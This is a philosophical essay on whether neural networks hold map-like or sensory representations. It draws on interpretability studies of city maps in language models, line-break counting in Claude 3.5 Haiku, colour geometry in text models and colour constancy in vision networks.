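$$\text{longitude} \approx w^{\top}h + c.$$

Moving $h$ along $w$ gradually changes the encoded longitude. If $w$ has the function of encoding longitude, this is close to what Block means by "iconic", although no part of the vector for Paris represents a part of Paris.

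The same vector may encode the country along another direction and the city's population along a third. If later layers can read each of these separately, the vector consists of recombinable parts that each stand for one property, which Quilty-Dunn takes to distinguish discursive representations. So a vector can be analogue along each direction and sentence-like in the way the directions combine. Its format depends on which differences between vectors the later layers respond to, and how, because a list of numbers has no format by itself.

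A grid also differs from a direction in that the whole grid is present whenever the network processes an image. The vector for one city is only a single point on the map, and the vectors for different cities may never occur together. Shea counts something as a structural representation only if its parts occur within a single episode of behaviour. A set of vectors from separate inputs is more like the honeybees' repertoire of dances, unless the network has to compare several of the vectors to answer one question.

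### Four cities

Suppose a researcher finds two directions in a language model that seem to encode how far east and how far north a city lies. The invented readings are (0, 0) for London, (1, −2) for Paris, (6, 1) for Berlin and (−1, −6) for Madrid. The table compares the distances between these points with the approximate distances between the cities.

| Pair | Ground distance (km) | Activation distance |
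|---|---|---|
| London–Paris | 340 | 2.2 |
| London–Berlin | 930 | 6.1 |
| London–Madrid | 1,260 | 6.1 |
| Paris–Berlin | 880 | 5.8 |
| Paris–Madrid | 1,050 | 4.5 |
| Berlin–Madrid | 1,870 | 9.9 |

If $p_i$ is the point for city $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the ground distance between cities $i$ and $j$, the match is

$$r = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert,\ d_{ij}\big) = 0.94.$$

The researcher cannot use the pebble trick to get this correlation, because the prompts determine which vector belongs to which city and the formula determines which relation to measure. Swapping the points for Paris and Berlin would lower it to −0.13. But a high correlation on six pairs could still be due to chance, and even a reliable one would not show that the model uses the distances.

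The map's mistakes allow a better test. It places Paris nearer to Madrid than to Berlin, although Berlin is about 170 kilometres closer. If the model compares these distances when asked which of the two cities is nearer to Paris, it should answer "Madrid". If it relies on remembered sentences about the cities, there is no reason to expect that mistake.

An intervention would be more decisive. Suppose the researcher moves the point for Paris to (7, −3). Paris is then 7.6 units from London, 4.1 from Berlin and 8.5 from Madrid. If the model uses the map, two of its answers should reverse. Berlin should now come out nearer to Paris than Madrid is, and nearer to London than Paris is. A shift of the same size at right angles to both of the map's directions should change neither answer, because it would leave the map unchanged.

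### Places and dates in Llama-2

The best-known evidence that a language model contains a map comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They studied Llama-2, a family of models trained on text, in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of places, people and works through each model, sometimes after a short prompt, and saved the activations at the last token of each name. For each layer, they then fitted a linear probe $W$ from the activations $A$ to the true coordinates or dates $Y$:

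$$\hat W = \arg\min_W\ \lVert Y - AW\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_2^2.$$

The second term discourages large weights, which would let the probe fit accidents of its training data.

*Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, an online digest of research, gives the main figures. The six datasets contained more than 180,000 names, including 39,585 places around the world. On these places, the linear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.911, so its predictions accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. A more flexible non-linear probe reached only 0.926, so most of the information it recovered was also available to the linear probe. The linear probe reached 0.835 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.359 for places within New York City.

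A probe could score well on the world map if the activations encoded only which country each place is in, because much of the variation in latitude and longitude is between countries. The New York result matters because country information doesn't help a probe locate places within a single city, and the map there is much rougher. Gurnee and Tegmark also ran a block-holdout test, which keeps whole regions out of the probe's training data. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), which extends their approach to 117 parts of the body, cites this test as evidence that the spatial features are directions in the activations.

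It is also unclear whether the probes found a flat map or a globe. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a forum post, describes probes that predict a landmark's position on a three-dimensional globe instead of its latitude and longitude. Some distances differ between the two layouts. For example, Fiji and Samoa lie on opposite sides of the 180-degree meridian, so they are almost 360 degrees apart on a flat map but only about 10 on a globe. If both layouts can be read from the same activations, a good fit to either does not show which one the model represents. The model's answers to questions about distances across the Pacific would be better evidence.

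A map of the world that a model can use when it reads "Paris" also seems more like geographical memory than perception. The stimulus is a name, and a city's latitude is not a property of its name or of the passage containing it.

Later researchers tested whether such a map affects a model's answers. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues trained probes for latitude and longitude on two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed each city's activations towards or away from the values the probes associated with its true position. Pushing them away made the models considerably worse at naming the city's country. Pushing them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

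This is evidence that the models use the position of each city's vector. But a model could say which country Tokyo is in by using Tokyo's vector alone, as a bee acts on one dance, without comparing Tokyo with any other city. To show that a model uses distances between cities, researchers would have to ask it questions whose answers depend on those distances, as in the example of the four cities.

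### A layout that models infer but rarely use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, set a task in which relations between positions do matter. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words in a grid or a line. For the grids, they generated text by walking at random from word to neighbouring word, and for the lines, they listed random pairs of neighbours. The model saw the words but not the layout. This task is closer to perception than the world map is, because the text the model reads is generated from the hidden layout.

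In four open models (three Gemma models and OLMo), the activations generally came to match the layout as the text grew longer. Lepori and colleagues measured this with the correlation used for the four cities, but counted steps along the grid instead of straight-line distances. This replicated earlier work by Park and colleagues.

The models were good at continuing the walk when they had to do so immediately. When the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, they often failed to name a valid next word, although their activations during the walk matched the layout just as well. Success at continuing immediately isn't strong evidence of a map either, since a model could copy a neighbour it had already seen.

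A second experiment ruled out copying. After the walk, the models saw examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and had to apply it to a new word. On the smaller grid, their accuracy was about 40 per cent, well above the 6 per cent expected from random guessing among 16 words, so the layout may have had some influence. But when Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 per cent. The models could often learn the rule, but they used the layout poorly when they had to infer it from the walk.

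Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations "largely inert". But they also found that when the same words appeared in the examples of the rule, their activations matched the grid less closely than they had during the walk. At least part of the problem may therefore be that the models did not carry the map over to the examples, where they needed it. Reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

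*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable evidence. Its hidden grid had 16 positions, each able to produce any of four words. The researchers withheld the transitions between certain words from neighbouring positions. After a long walk through the grid, the model still gave the withheld neighbours higher scores than words from non-adjacent positions. It could not have copied these transitions, so it must have used some of the structure in the text. It might have done so by grouping words that appear in similar contexts, which requires information about which positions are adjacent but not about how far apart distant positions are.

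Training on images does not seem to provide the missing ability. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, in random order, and asked them to count each kind of shape. Models trained on images did much better when they saw the finished drawing than when they saw only the program. Given only the program, they did about as well as the text-only models they were built from, and probes found no more visual structure in their activations than in those of the text-only models.

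Singh and colleagues then trained a model to produce, when given the program, the internal vectors it would have produced from the drawing. They did not train it on the counting task, but its counting improved. This resembles Shea's test, since bringing the activations closer to the layout of the picture made the model more successful. It is weaker evidence than a direct edit would be, because the training may also have taught the model other things about such programs.

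### Cities or the words for them

Even if a language model uses a map, it might represent something other than the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to predict their messages. It might learn to reply convincingly about coconuts without being able to represent them. Iwan Williams considers whether a structural correspondence could overcome this objection. A rival explanation of such a correspondence is that the model's activations mirror statistical relations between words, which happen to mirror relations between things. The same question arises for activations for colour words, which mirror relations between colours.

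He requires that the model's processing be sensitive to relations between its activations, and that its success depend on how well those relations match relations in the world. For the first requirement, he cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a vector at certain layers, and that the same vector turned "China" into "Beijing". The method had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and the idea that the model computes the offset between one country and its capital and applies it to another is still a guess. But the experiment is the right kind of evidence, because it concerns a relation between vectors rather than a single vector.

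Williams judges a model's success by what it was trained to do, so the same answer can be a success for one model and a failure for another. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people did not know and kept writing "Warsaw". Answering "Warsaw" would still be a success for a model trained only to predict text, but a failure for one tuned to give true answers. Williams therefore objects that Chen and colleagues judged two purely predictive models by whether they named the right country, when they should have measured how well the models predicted text.

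A predictive model might still rely on a map of the world as a step towards predicting text. To test this, Williams proposes adjusting the model's activations to match either real-world relations or the statistical relations between words, then comparing how much each change improves performance. The experiment needs cases where the two differ. For example, texts about Australia may mention Sydney more often than Canberra, the capital. If matching the true capitals improved the model's predictions more than matching the most common word pairs did, that would be evidence that the model represents the world. Chen and colleagues altered only the match with real geography, so their results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

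## Sense-like structure in models that receive only text

Any sensory-level representation in a model that receives only text has to be built from tokens. It could track a property of the text itself, such as how far along a line a word appears, or it could mirror the structure of something the model has only read about, such as which colours look alike. These possibilities need separate treatment because a word's position in a line is a property of the model's input, whereas a model that reads the word "orange" receives no colour.

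### Deciding where to break a line

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed line width, so a model predicting such text has to predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit. A person can see how much room is left, but a language model receives a list of integers, one for each token, with no letters or margins. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts these line breaks.

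The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put new ones in at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters per line, and the last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the line has to break before the word. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits on the line.

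Let $c$ be the number of characters since the last break, $k$ the line width, and $n$ the length of the next word with its space. The model should break the line when

$$k - c < n.$$

In the example, $50 - 42 = 8$ is less than 9. The input states none of these numbers.

The character count is computed from the tokens' initial vectors, or embeddings, which already encode each token's length in characters. Five attention heads in the first layer combine these lengths. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then shifts its attention to recent tokens. The attention remaining on the break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens ago the line began. The head's output corresponds to about four times that number, since a typical token is about four characters long, with a correction if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. The five heads together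 account for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97 per cent.

These activations clearly indicate the character count in the sense that they make the correct count more probable. They do not meet Dretske's strict definition, because classifiers trained on them are typically off by about five characters.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace. This arrangement is more complicated than a single direction, although a linear probe recovers the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Ten sparse features each cover part of the curve. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. The features resemble place cells in rats, and their ranges widen as the count grows, as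 the ranges of number-sensitive cells do in animals.

The curve is a compromise between using one dimension and using 150. To keep 150 counts distinguishable along one straight direction, the model would need very long vectors at one end, while giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. The curve fits into six, but packing it into so few makes it ripple. As two counts move apart, their similarity falls, becomes negative, and then rises again at still larger separations. The curve therefore captures which counts are neighbours well, but captures how far apart distant counts are less well.

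### Comparing the count with the margin

The model represents the line width on a similar curve, in the vectors at the line-break tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call the attention heads that compare the two "boundary heads". A head attends more to an earlier position when a vector computed from the current token has a large inner product with a vector computed from that position. In a boundary head, the weights that compute these vectors rotate one curve relative to the other.

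An idealised case, with both curves drawn as the same circle, shows why this works. Put count $c$ at the angle $\alpha c$ and width $k$ at the angle $\alpha k$, and let the head turn the counts forward by $\delta$ characters. For vectors of length 1, the inner product is

$$\cos\big(\alpha(c + \delta - k)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $\delta$ characters are left. With $\alpha = 2^\circ$ and $\delta = 8$, the result is 1 for a count of 42 on a line of 50, and also for a count of 92 on a line of 100. For a count of 42 on a line of 100, it is −0.17. One head can thus detect an approaching margin at many different widths. If the model held the count and the width as single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without a peak near the margin.

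Each of Haiku's boundary heads responds equally on either side of its peak, so a single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their summed output separates the values that matter.

The decision comes late in the network, where the space left and the length of the likely next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the researchers added the two vectors, a plane separated the cases in which the word fits from those in which it does not. On real text this plane had an AUC of 0.91, which means that it would correctly rank a randomly chosen place where the line should break against one where it should not 91 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining error comes from the model's wrong guesses at the next word.

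Gurnee and colleagues then deleted the six-dimensional subspace in an early layer, which made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for a different count. Doing this in only those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Experiments on the number of characters remaining gave similar results. This is much better evidence that the model uses this structure than exists for most map-like structures in language models.

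It also fits Shea's requirement that processing be sensitive to relations between vehicles, which the experiment that moved cities' vectors did not test. A boundary head compares two vectors within one computation, and its response depends on how their positions are related. The positions lie on different curves, so the head matches one map against another rather than measuring a distance on a single map. But the relation it responds to corresponds to the space left on the line, which the task requires.

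There is also some evidence about what the count subspace does. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at one fixed width and tested it throughout training. Early on, deleting the count subspace had no effect. As the curve formed, the model began to predict breaks accurately, and deleting the subspace raised the loss more and more. This is the pattern to expect if training preserves a state because of its effect on the loss, although a small model with a single task has little else for training to preserve.

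### Strings that disrupt the count

Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend instead to the string "@@" in a diff, a file that lists changes to computer code. In a diff, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads divided their attention between the previous line break and "@@", and the model no longer predicted the next break reliably.

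To test whether any odd string would have the same effect, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Before the insertions, the probability of a line break was 0.79. Most pairs lowered it only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs had a much stronger effect, most of them related to code, such as ">>" and "||". The more a pair diverted the counting heads' attention, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction. The "@@" string also affected the model's answers about which of two lines was shorter.

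They compare these cases with visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks, but they do not claim a direct analogy. One possible explanation for both is that the system applies a useful cue in the wrong setting. Perspective helps people judge size in a real scene but can mislead them in a drawing, just as counting from "@@" works in a diff but not in a sentence about metals.

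Whether the count state misrepresents the line depends on its content. The state is false after a stray "@@" if it represents the number of characters since the last line break, but it may be true if it represents the number since the last line break or "@@". This is the disjunction problem again, and the history of training does not obviously settle it, because restarting the count at "@@" presumably improved predictions in diffs. The state's function may be better described as indicating how far the current line has run from wherever its count should begin. That description covers both prose and diffs, and it makes the response to a stray "@@" an error. Harding's test would be to restore the true count while the model processes the altered prompt and see whether the line break returns.

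### Open models and other quantities

Anthropic does not release Haiku's weights, so other researchers have looked for the same structure in models with public weights. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) tested several model families on 1,000 documents wrapped to 150 characters a line. GPT-2 models predicted between 12 and 20 per cent of the line breaks correctly, while Gemma-2 models predicted 71 to 78 per cent. Size did not explain the gap, since the largest GPT-2 model did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. They suspect that the training data matter more, particularly the amount of text with fixed formatting.

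Linear probes for the count gave similar results, with a best $R^2$ of 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.36 for GPT-2. The averaged activations of the better models formed smooth curves like Haiku's. Unlike in Haiku, the count was never easiest to read in the first two layers, and in one model the best layer was the eighteenth. That model, from the Gemma-3 family, reached an $R^2$ of only 0.49, although Gemma-3 models were good at the task, so a linear probe may miss much of what some models use. The researchers' evidence is all correlational, and the shape of the curves may partly reflect the range of counts they averaged, because one full turn in the stronger models took about 155 characters, close to the width to which they had wrapped the text.

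Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added interventions on one open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They found a helix in its fifth layer, and deleting the three dimensions that contain it sharply increased the model's errors, whereas deleting three random dimensions made no difference. Next they tried to improve the map. An ideal helix places count $v$ at

$$u_v = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \frac{v}{T}\right),$$

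where $T$ is the number of characters in one turn. They trained a small add-on to move the activations towards this shape, without ever rewarding correct line breaks.

| Version of the model | Fit to ideal helix ($R^2$) | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on the helix only | 0.93 | 7.3 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |

The model needs the helix, but the roughness of the original helix does not seem to cause most of its mistakes. When Todd and colleagues copied only the cleaned-up helix into the original model, the average error fell no further than 12.9. Training on line breaks reduced the error most, yet hardly changed the helix. Training towards the ideal shape must therefore have improved something else as well, so its success is not clear support for Shea's account, which predicts that a more accurate correspondence makes a model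 more successful.

Counting characters might be a special case. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves for other ordered quantities in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They trained probes, then measured how many dimensions capture 90 per cent of the variation among the averaged activations. The table shows probe accuracy on new examples, except for numeric magnitude, where it shows $R^2$.

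| Quantity | Best probe score in each model | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Column in a table | 0.98–1.00 | 1 |
| Depth of nested brackets | 0.53–0.57 | 1 |
| Indentation of code | 0.94–0.95 | 2–3 |
| Row in a table | 0.75–0.82 | 1–4 |
| Magnitude of a number | 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar count columns and brackets as matches with the curve in Haiku, but the match for brackets is weak. In the smaller Gemma model, the averages for nine of the eleven depths (2 to 10) are nearly identical, and only depth 0 stands apart. One dimension is enough to capture that difference, but the averages barely form a map of depth. For numeric magnitude, the averages showed no clear order, even though the probes could partly recover the magnitude.

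The Qwen model had attention heads that rotate the structure for indentation while keeping its order, as Haiku's boundary heads do. The Gemma models rearranged indentation much less, although probes could read it from them equally well. Heads in the Qwen model also rearranged the activations for numeric magnitude, but without preserving the order.

Bassi and Tomar also swapped the three main dimensions between tokens with different values. For indentation, this reduced a probe's accuracy by 49 to 67 percentage points, while swapping random dimensions had almost no effect. They acknowledge that this shows where the information is but not whether the model's predictions depend on it. Evidence from other models therefore only partly supports the full pattern found in Haiku, from curve to comparison to behaviour.

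### Colours learned from words

An orderly curve alone is not a sign of anything sensory, because dates, which nobody sees or hears, can form one too. Gurnee and colleagues point out that in earlier work by Modell and colleagues, colours ordered by hue and the dates of the year both formed a curve like the seam of a baseball. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) similarly reports that a small Qwen model arranges digits, months and adjectives of size in order, each in its own subspace.

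In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain how text alone can produce such shapes. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so January is related to February as June is to July. They prove that this kind of symmetry governs the geometry of word embeddings, which for months is a circle. If people mention similar colours in similar contexts, the same mechanism could arrange colour words too.

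In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested text-only models, much smaller than current ones, for perceptual structure. The researchers compared the models' activations for English colour words with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space whose axes run from dark to light, from green to red and from blue to yellow. Distances in CIELAB approximate how different two colours look to people. To get a vector for each word, the researchers averaged its activations over 366 sentences built from simple templates, such as one for stating that an object is a certain colour.

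One of their measures is the rank correlation between how similar two colour words' vectors are and how close the colours are in CIELAB, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In the controlled sentences, the best layer of one model, BERT, reached 0.24, which was statistically significant but low. A simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector reached 0.23. Warm colours matched better than cool ones, and words that often occur in set phrases matched worse, which suggests that the structure depends on how people use colour words.

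BERT's result on their other measure looks more impressive, but it is only slightly better than the result from plain statistics about which words occur next to each other. They fitted a linear map from word vectors to CIELAB and subtracted its score when the colours were shuffled at random. The difference was 0.76 for BERT and 0.72 for the plain statistics, where 1 would be perfect. This measure also relies on human vision in another way. 51 people had named the 330 colour samples, and the researchers represented each sample by a blend of the vectors for the names people gave it, so a sample that some called "blue" and others "green" got a vector between the two. Even arbitrary word vectors might do fairly well on this test, because the naming data already place similar colours together.

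Later work asked larger models for their judgments. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) compared how people and GPT models rated the similarity of pairs of stimuli. These were the highest correlations for each kind of stimulus:

| Stimulus | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Colour | 0.89 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 0.57 |
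| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 0.42 |

Pitch and loudness each depend largely on a quantity that people write as a number, and colours have standard codes. Text has no comparable notation for the difference in sound between an oboe and a clarinet. This may be why timbre had the lowest correlation, though the correlations alone are not enough to confirm it.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how such ratings yield familiar structures, including the colour wheel and a helix of rising pitches on which notes an octave apart line up. It also cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's long-standing objection that human similarity judgments break the rules that distances obey. If he was right, a spatial map is only an approximate standard even for people. The ratings are also verbal outputs, so a model could produce them from stored facts about colours without any internal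 state arranged like a colour wheel.

Evidence from inside recent models is less favourable than the ratings. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) ran nearly 30,000 colour descriptions through six models, five trained only on text and one trained on images. At every layer, they compared the similarities among the activations with those in CIELAB, scoring alignment from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Across all six models, scores ranged from 0 to about 0.2, peaking in early or middle layers and falling sharply towards the output. Alignment between languages was higher, from 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that text gives models a shared geometry of colour language, not of colour perception.

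The low scores are partly due to the data. Many of the descriptions came from a website where people invent names for colours, including "garden's darkest night" and the French for "girlfriend". A human reader could not infer much about the colour from these names either. A set of standard colour samples gave higher and more lasting alignment. Linear probes classified colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy in the layers where alignment peaked. So the models' activations contain much information about which colour a phrase names, but the distances between those activations correspond poorly to how different the colours look.

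Text supplies some visual structure beyond colour. Singh and colleagues, who gave models programs that draw shapes, also tried to match the models' activations for each text with the output of an image network that had never trained on text. They matched texts to pictures more often than chance would predict, and more often than with an untrained language model. The same was true for captions of real photographs.

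None of these studies shows that a model uses the layout of its colour words. An experiment like the one on the count in Haiku could test this. Researchers could move the activation for "orange" towards the one for "blue" along the colour dimensions and check whether the model then judged orange to be more like blue than like red.

Even a positive result would leave these states poor candidates for sensory-level representations. A person blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue, but this knowledge does not let her see any colour. When a model reads "orange", its state responds to the word, and it would respond in the same way if the writer were lying or had never seen the thing described. People who can see put the structure into the text, and the model recovers part of it.

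### Whether tokens can be stimuli

The line count avoids this problem because the line is present in the input. Gurnee and colleagues accordingly use the vocabulary of perception with little hesitation, writing in the archival version of their paper that language models can "perceive visual properties of text". They argue that the early layers of a language model do for text what the early layers of a vision model do for images. Bats sense echoes and migratory birds sense magnetic fields because those signals are useful where they live, and a language model's environment is text.

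The same thing can be both a symbol and a stimulus. A typesetter who checks whether "aluminum" fits on a line treats the word as an object with a width and can ignore what it means. Haiku's counting heads do something comparable, since they use a token's length whatever the word refers to. One objection is that text consists of symbols people devised to carry meanings, whereas the senses respond to physical quantities such as light and sound. This objection has more force against colour words, where the structure depends on what the words mean, than against the counting heads.

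A better objection is that the model's input does not contain the length of a word. A long line casts a long image on the retina, but the integer for "aluminum" is no longer than the integer for "tin", and nothing in it indicates eight letters. The model has to supply the length from what it learned in training. Similarly, someone who hears a text over the telephone and knows how the words are spelled can accurately work out where a typist will need to start a new line, but we would say that she calculates the length of the line rather than perceives it.

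Defenders can reply that all perception depends on learning or evolution to interpret its signals. Nerve impulses from the eye are not long or coloured either, so the brain has to recover length and colour from them. But impulses from the retina preserve spatial relations in the image, while the numbering of tokens is arbitrary, and training built the orderly arrangement of lengths in Haiku's embeddings from scratch. The line count therefore does not qualify as sensory if a sensory state must preserve structure that was already in the signal, but it does if the state only has to track a property of the stimulus or its source and guide behaviour accordingly. The count is also not a draft of a spoken number, because the model uses it to place a line break and not to say "forty-two".

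The dispute also depends on whether the model counts tokens or characters. A count of characters would have more distal content than a count of tokens, because tokens are the signal the model receives and characters belong to the written line from which a tokeniser produced that signal. The heads correct for long and short tokens, which suggests that the model counts characters. A further test would be to tokenise the same line differently, for example by splitting "aluminum" into "alum" and "inum". If the count at the end of the word stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it tracks the line of text itself.

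## Marks of perception in artificial networks

Some cells in a frog's retina, once nicknamed "bug detectors" by scientists, fire strongly when a small dark spot moves across the retina. But a frog usually ignores a large, distant object that casts a small spot, and it tries to eat a small, nearby object that casts a large one. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, use these findings to illustrate a distinction between registering a stimulus and perceiving an object, which Tyler Burge drew in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). The retinal cells merely register a stimulus, since their firing depends on the size of the spot, while the frog's feeding response depends on the size of the object. According to Burge, perception begins with constancies of this kind, in which the response to an object's size, shape or colour stays the same while the stimulus changes.

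The frog's "bug detectors" come very early in its visual system, so an early state is not necessarily perceptual. An edge filter in the first layer of a network is also early, but the contrast it responds to could come from the rim of a cup, a shadow or a stripe of paint.

Constancy is difficult because many scenes can produce the same stimulus. A square table seen from a chair casts the same image on the retina as a table of some other shape seen from above. Burge thinks visual systems solve this problem with "formation principles", automatic processes that favour the causes most common in the perceiver's surroundings. If the actual cause is unusual, the perceiver misperceives it. He holds that a sensory state represents something if and only if it comes from a constancy mechanism. He also thinks the state must have the function of indicating something, but he distinguishes failing in that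 function from being inaccurate, because a fast, inaccurate system can serve an animal better than a slow, accurate one.

### Following the surface or the light

Suppose a grey object reflects 40 per cent of the light at both long and short wavelengths, and a white wall behind it reflects 90 per cent. A second, yellowish object reflects 50 per cent at long wavelengths and 25 per cent at short. Neutral light supplies 100 units at each wavelength, while bluish light supplies 80 at long wavelengths and 160 at short. Each cell of the table gives the long-wavelength value first.

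| Object and light | Light from object | Light from wall | Object divided by wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, neutral light | 40, 40 | 90, 90 | 0.44, 0.44 |
| Grey, bluish light | 32, 64 | 72, 144 | 0.44, 0.44 |
| Yellowish, bluish light | 40, 40 | 72, 144 | 0.56, 0.28 |

A grey object in neutral light and a yellowish one in bluish light can send identical light to a camera, so a filter that covers only the object must respond identically to both. Dividing the light from the object by the light from a wall under the same illumination distinguishes the two objects and gives the grey one the same value under both lights. A state can therefore be colour constant only if it depends on more of the scene than the object.

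To test a layer, let $h_0$ be the activations at the object's position for the grey object in neutral light. Let $h_R$ be those for the same object in bluish light, and $h_T$ those for the yellowish object in bluish light. One possible index is

$$I = \frac{\lVert h_0 - h_T\rVert}{\lVert h_0 - h_T\rVert + \lVert h_0 - h_R\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the activations follow the surface and 0 if they follow the light. A layer passes if the index stays near 1 for lights that the network never met in training.

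Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, trained networks to identify surface colours. Each picture showed an object floating in a computer-generated room, and the network had to determine which of 1,600 standard colour samples covered it. The researchers used 2,115 object shapes and 279 natural lights, then tested the networks under four new lights. Their main network, which has only three convolutional layers and two more before its output, showed a high degree of colour constancy. Like people, it did better when the light varied between blue and yellow, as daylight does, than between red and green. Constancy fell when the researchers removed coloured patches from the back wall or took away the background, so the network was using the surroundings. Constancy also increased gradually from layer to layer, as one would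 expect if the earliest responses only register the light.

Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, gave a network and 20 people the same task. In virtual reality, participants memorised a grey lizard under neutral light and then had to find it among five lizards under coloured light. One lizard had the same surface as the original ($R$), and another sent the same light to the eye ($T$). From the choices, the researchers estimated the colour $M$ that would have matched the participant's memory, and computed

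$$\mathrm{CCI} = 100 \times \frac{|T - M|}{|T - R|}.$$

A score of 100 means the choice follows the surface, and 0 means it follows the light. The network was scored in the same way, using its estimates of each lizard's surface colour. Both the network and the people scored high in the ordinary scenes, but lower when the lizard sat on a leaf whose colour did not change with the light, or when the researchers altered the average colour of the scene to offset the light. In the example above, a wall that still sent out 90 and 90 in bluish light would make the grey object look blue, because the ratios would become 0.36 and 0.71. The researchers had adjusted the last part of the network using only the ordinary scenes, so the network had not learned these errors from examples.

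Both studies trained networks to recover surface colour. They show that networks can acquire colour constancy and that its failures can resemble human ones, but they do not show that a network trained to label or describe photographs has colour constancy.

Size constancy has a similar test. An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ casts an image of height

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length. A state passes if it stays the same when the object moves away and differs between a small near object and a large far one whose images are equally tall. A network could pass by combining image height with an estimate of distance. *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* does not test this: *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) defines an index of relative size, which compares the effects of resizing an object's parts in and out of proportion. A network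 could score well on it by responding to proportions in the image alone.

The evidence about distance is more informative. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) examined a network that estimates distance from one photograph. The network estimated an obstacle's distance well when it had both the obstacle's apparent size and its vertical position in the picture. It slightly overestimated the distance from position alone and could not estimate it from apparent size alone. Vertical position is a good guide if the ground is flat and the camera stays at one height, so the network's use of it is much like one of Burge's formation principles. It should also produce a characteristic error, in which the network overestimates the distance to an object hanging in the air.

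### Whether constancy is enough

Adams and Maher deny that constancy is sufficient for representation. A mammal's shivering has the function of indicating that its body is too cold, and it can occur when the body is warm, yet Burge counts it as a mere response. The main difference is that a constancy mechanism has the function of indicating something further away. Burge thinks this matters because such a mechanism separates reality from appearance. Adams and Maher reply that the retinal image is as real as a table, and is not an appearance, because it represents nothing. They also doubt that variation in the stimulus can make the difference, since a sphere casts the same outline from every direction, but we perceive spheres as well as cubes.

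Adams and Maher's other objection is that constancy mechanisms often misjudge sizes in predictable ways and cannot correct themselves. Something that cannot correct itself has to be held to a standard by something else, so they conclude that these mechanisms are subject to a standard of accuracy only as parts of a larger system. Their example of such a system is a troop of vervet monkeys, in which adults may punish the young for false alarm calls and reward correct ones.

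A frozen network, like the window, does not change in response to its errors. During training its weights do change in response to errors, but a separate program makes the changes. One could count the network and that program as a single system, much as the vervets' troop includes the adults who do the correcting. The frozen copy would then be a part removed from that system, and whether the standard still applied to it would depend on whether its history in the system counts.

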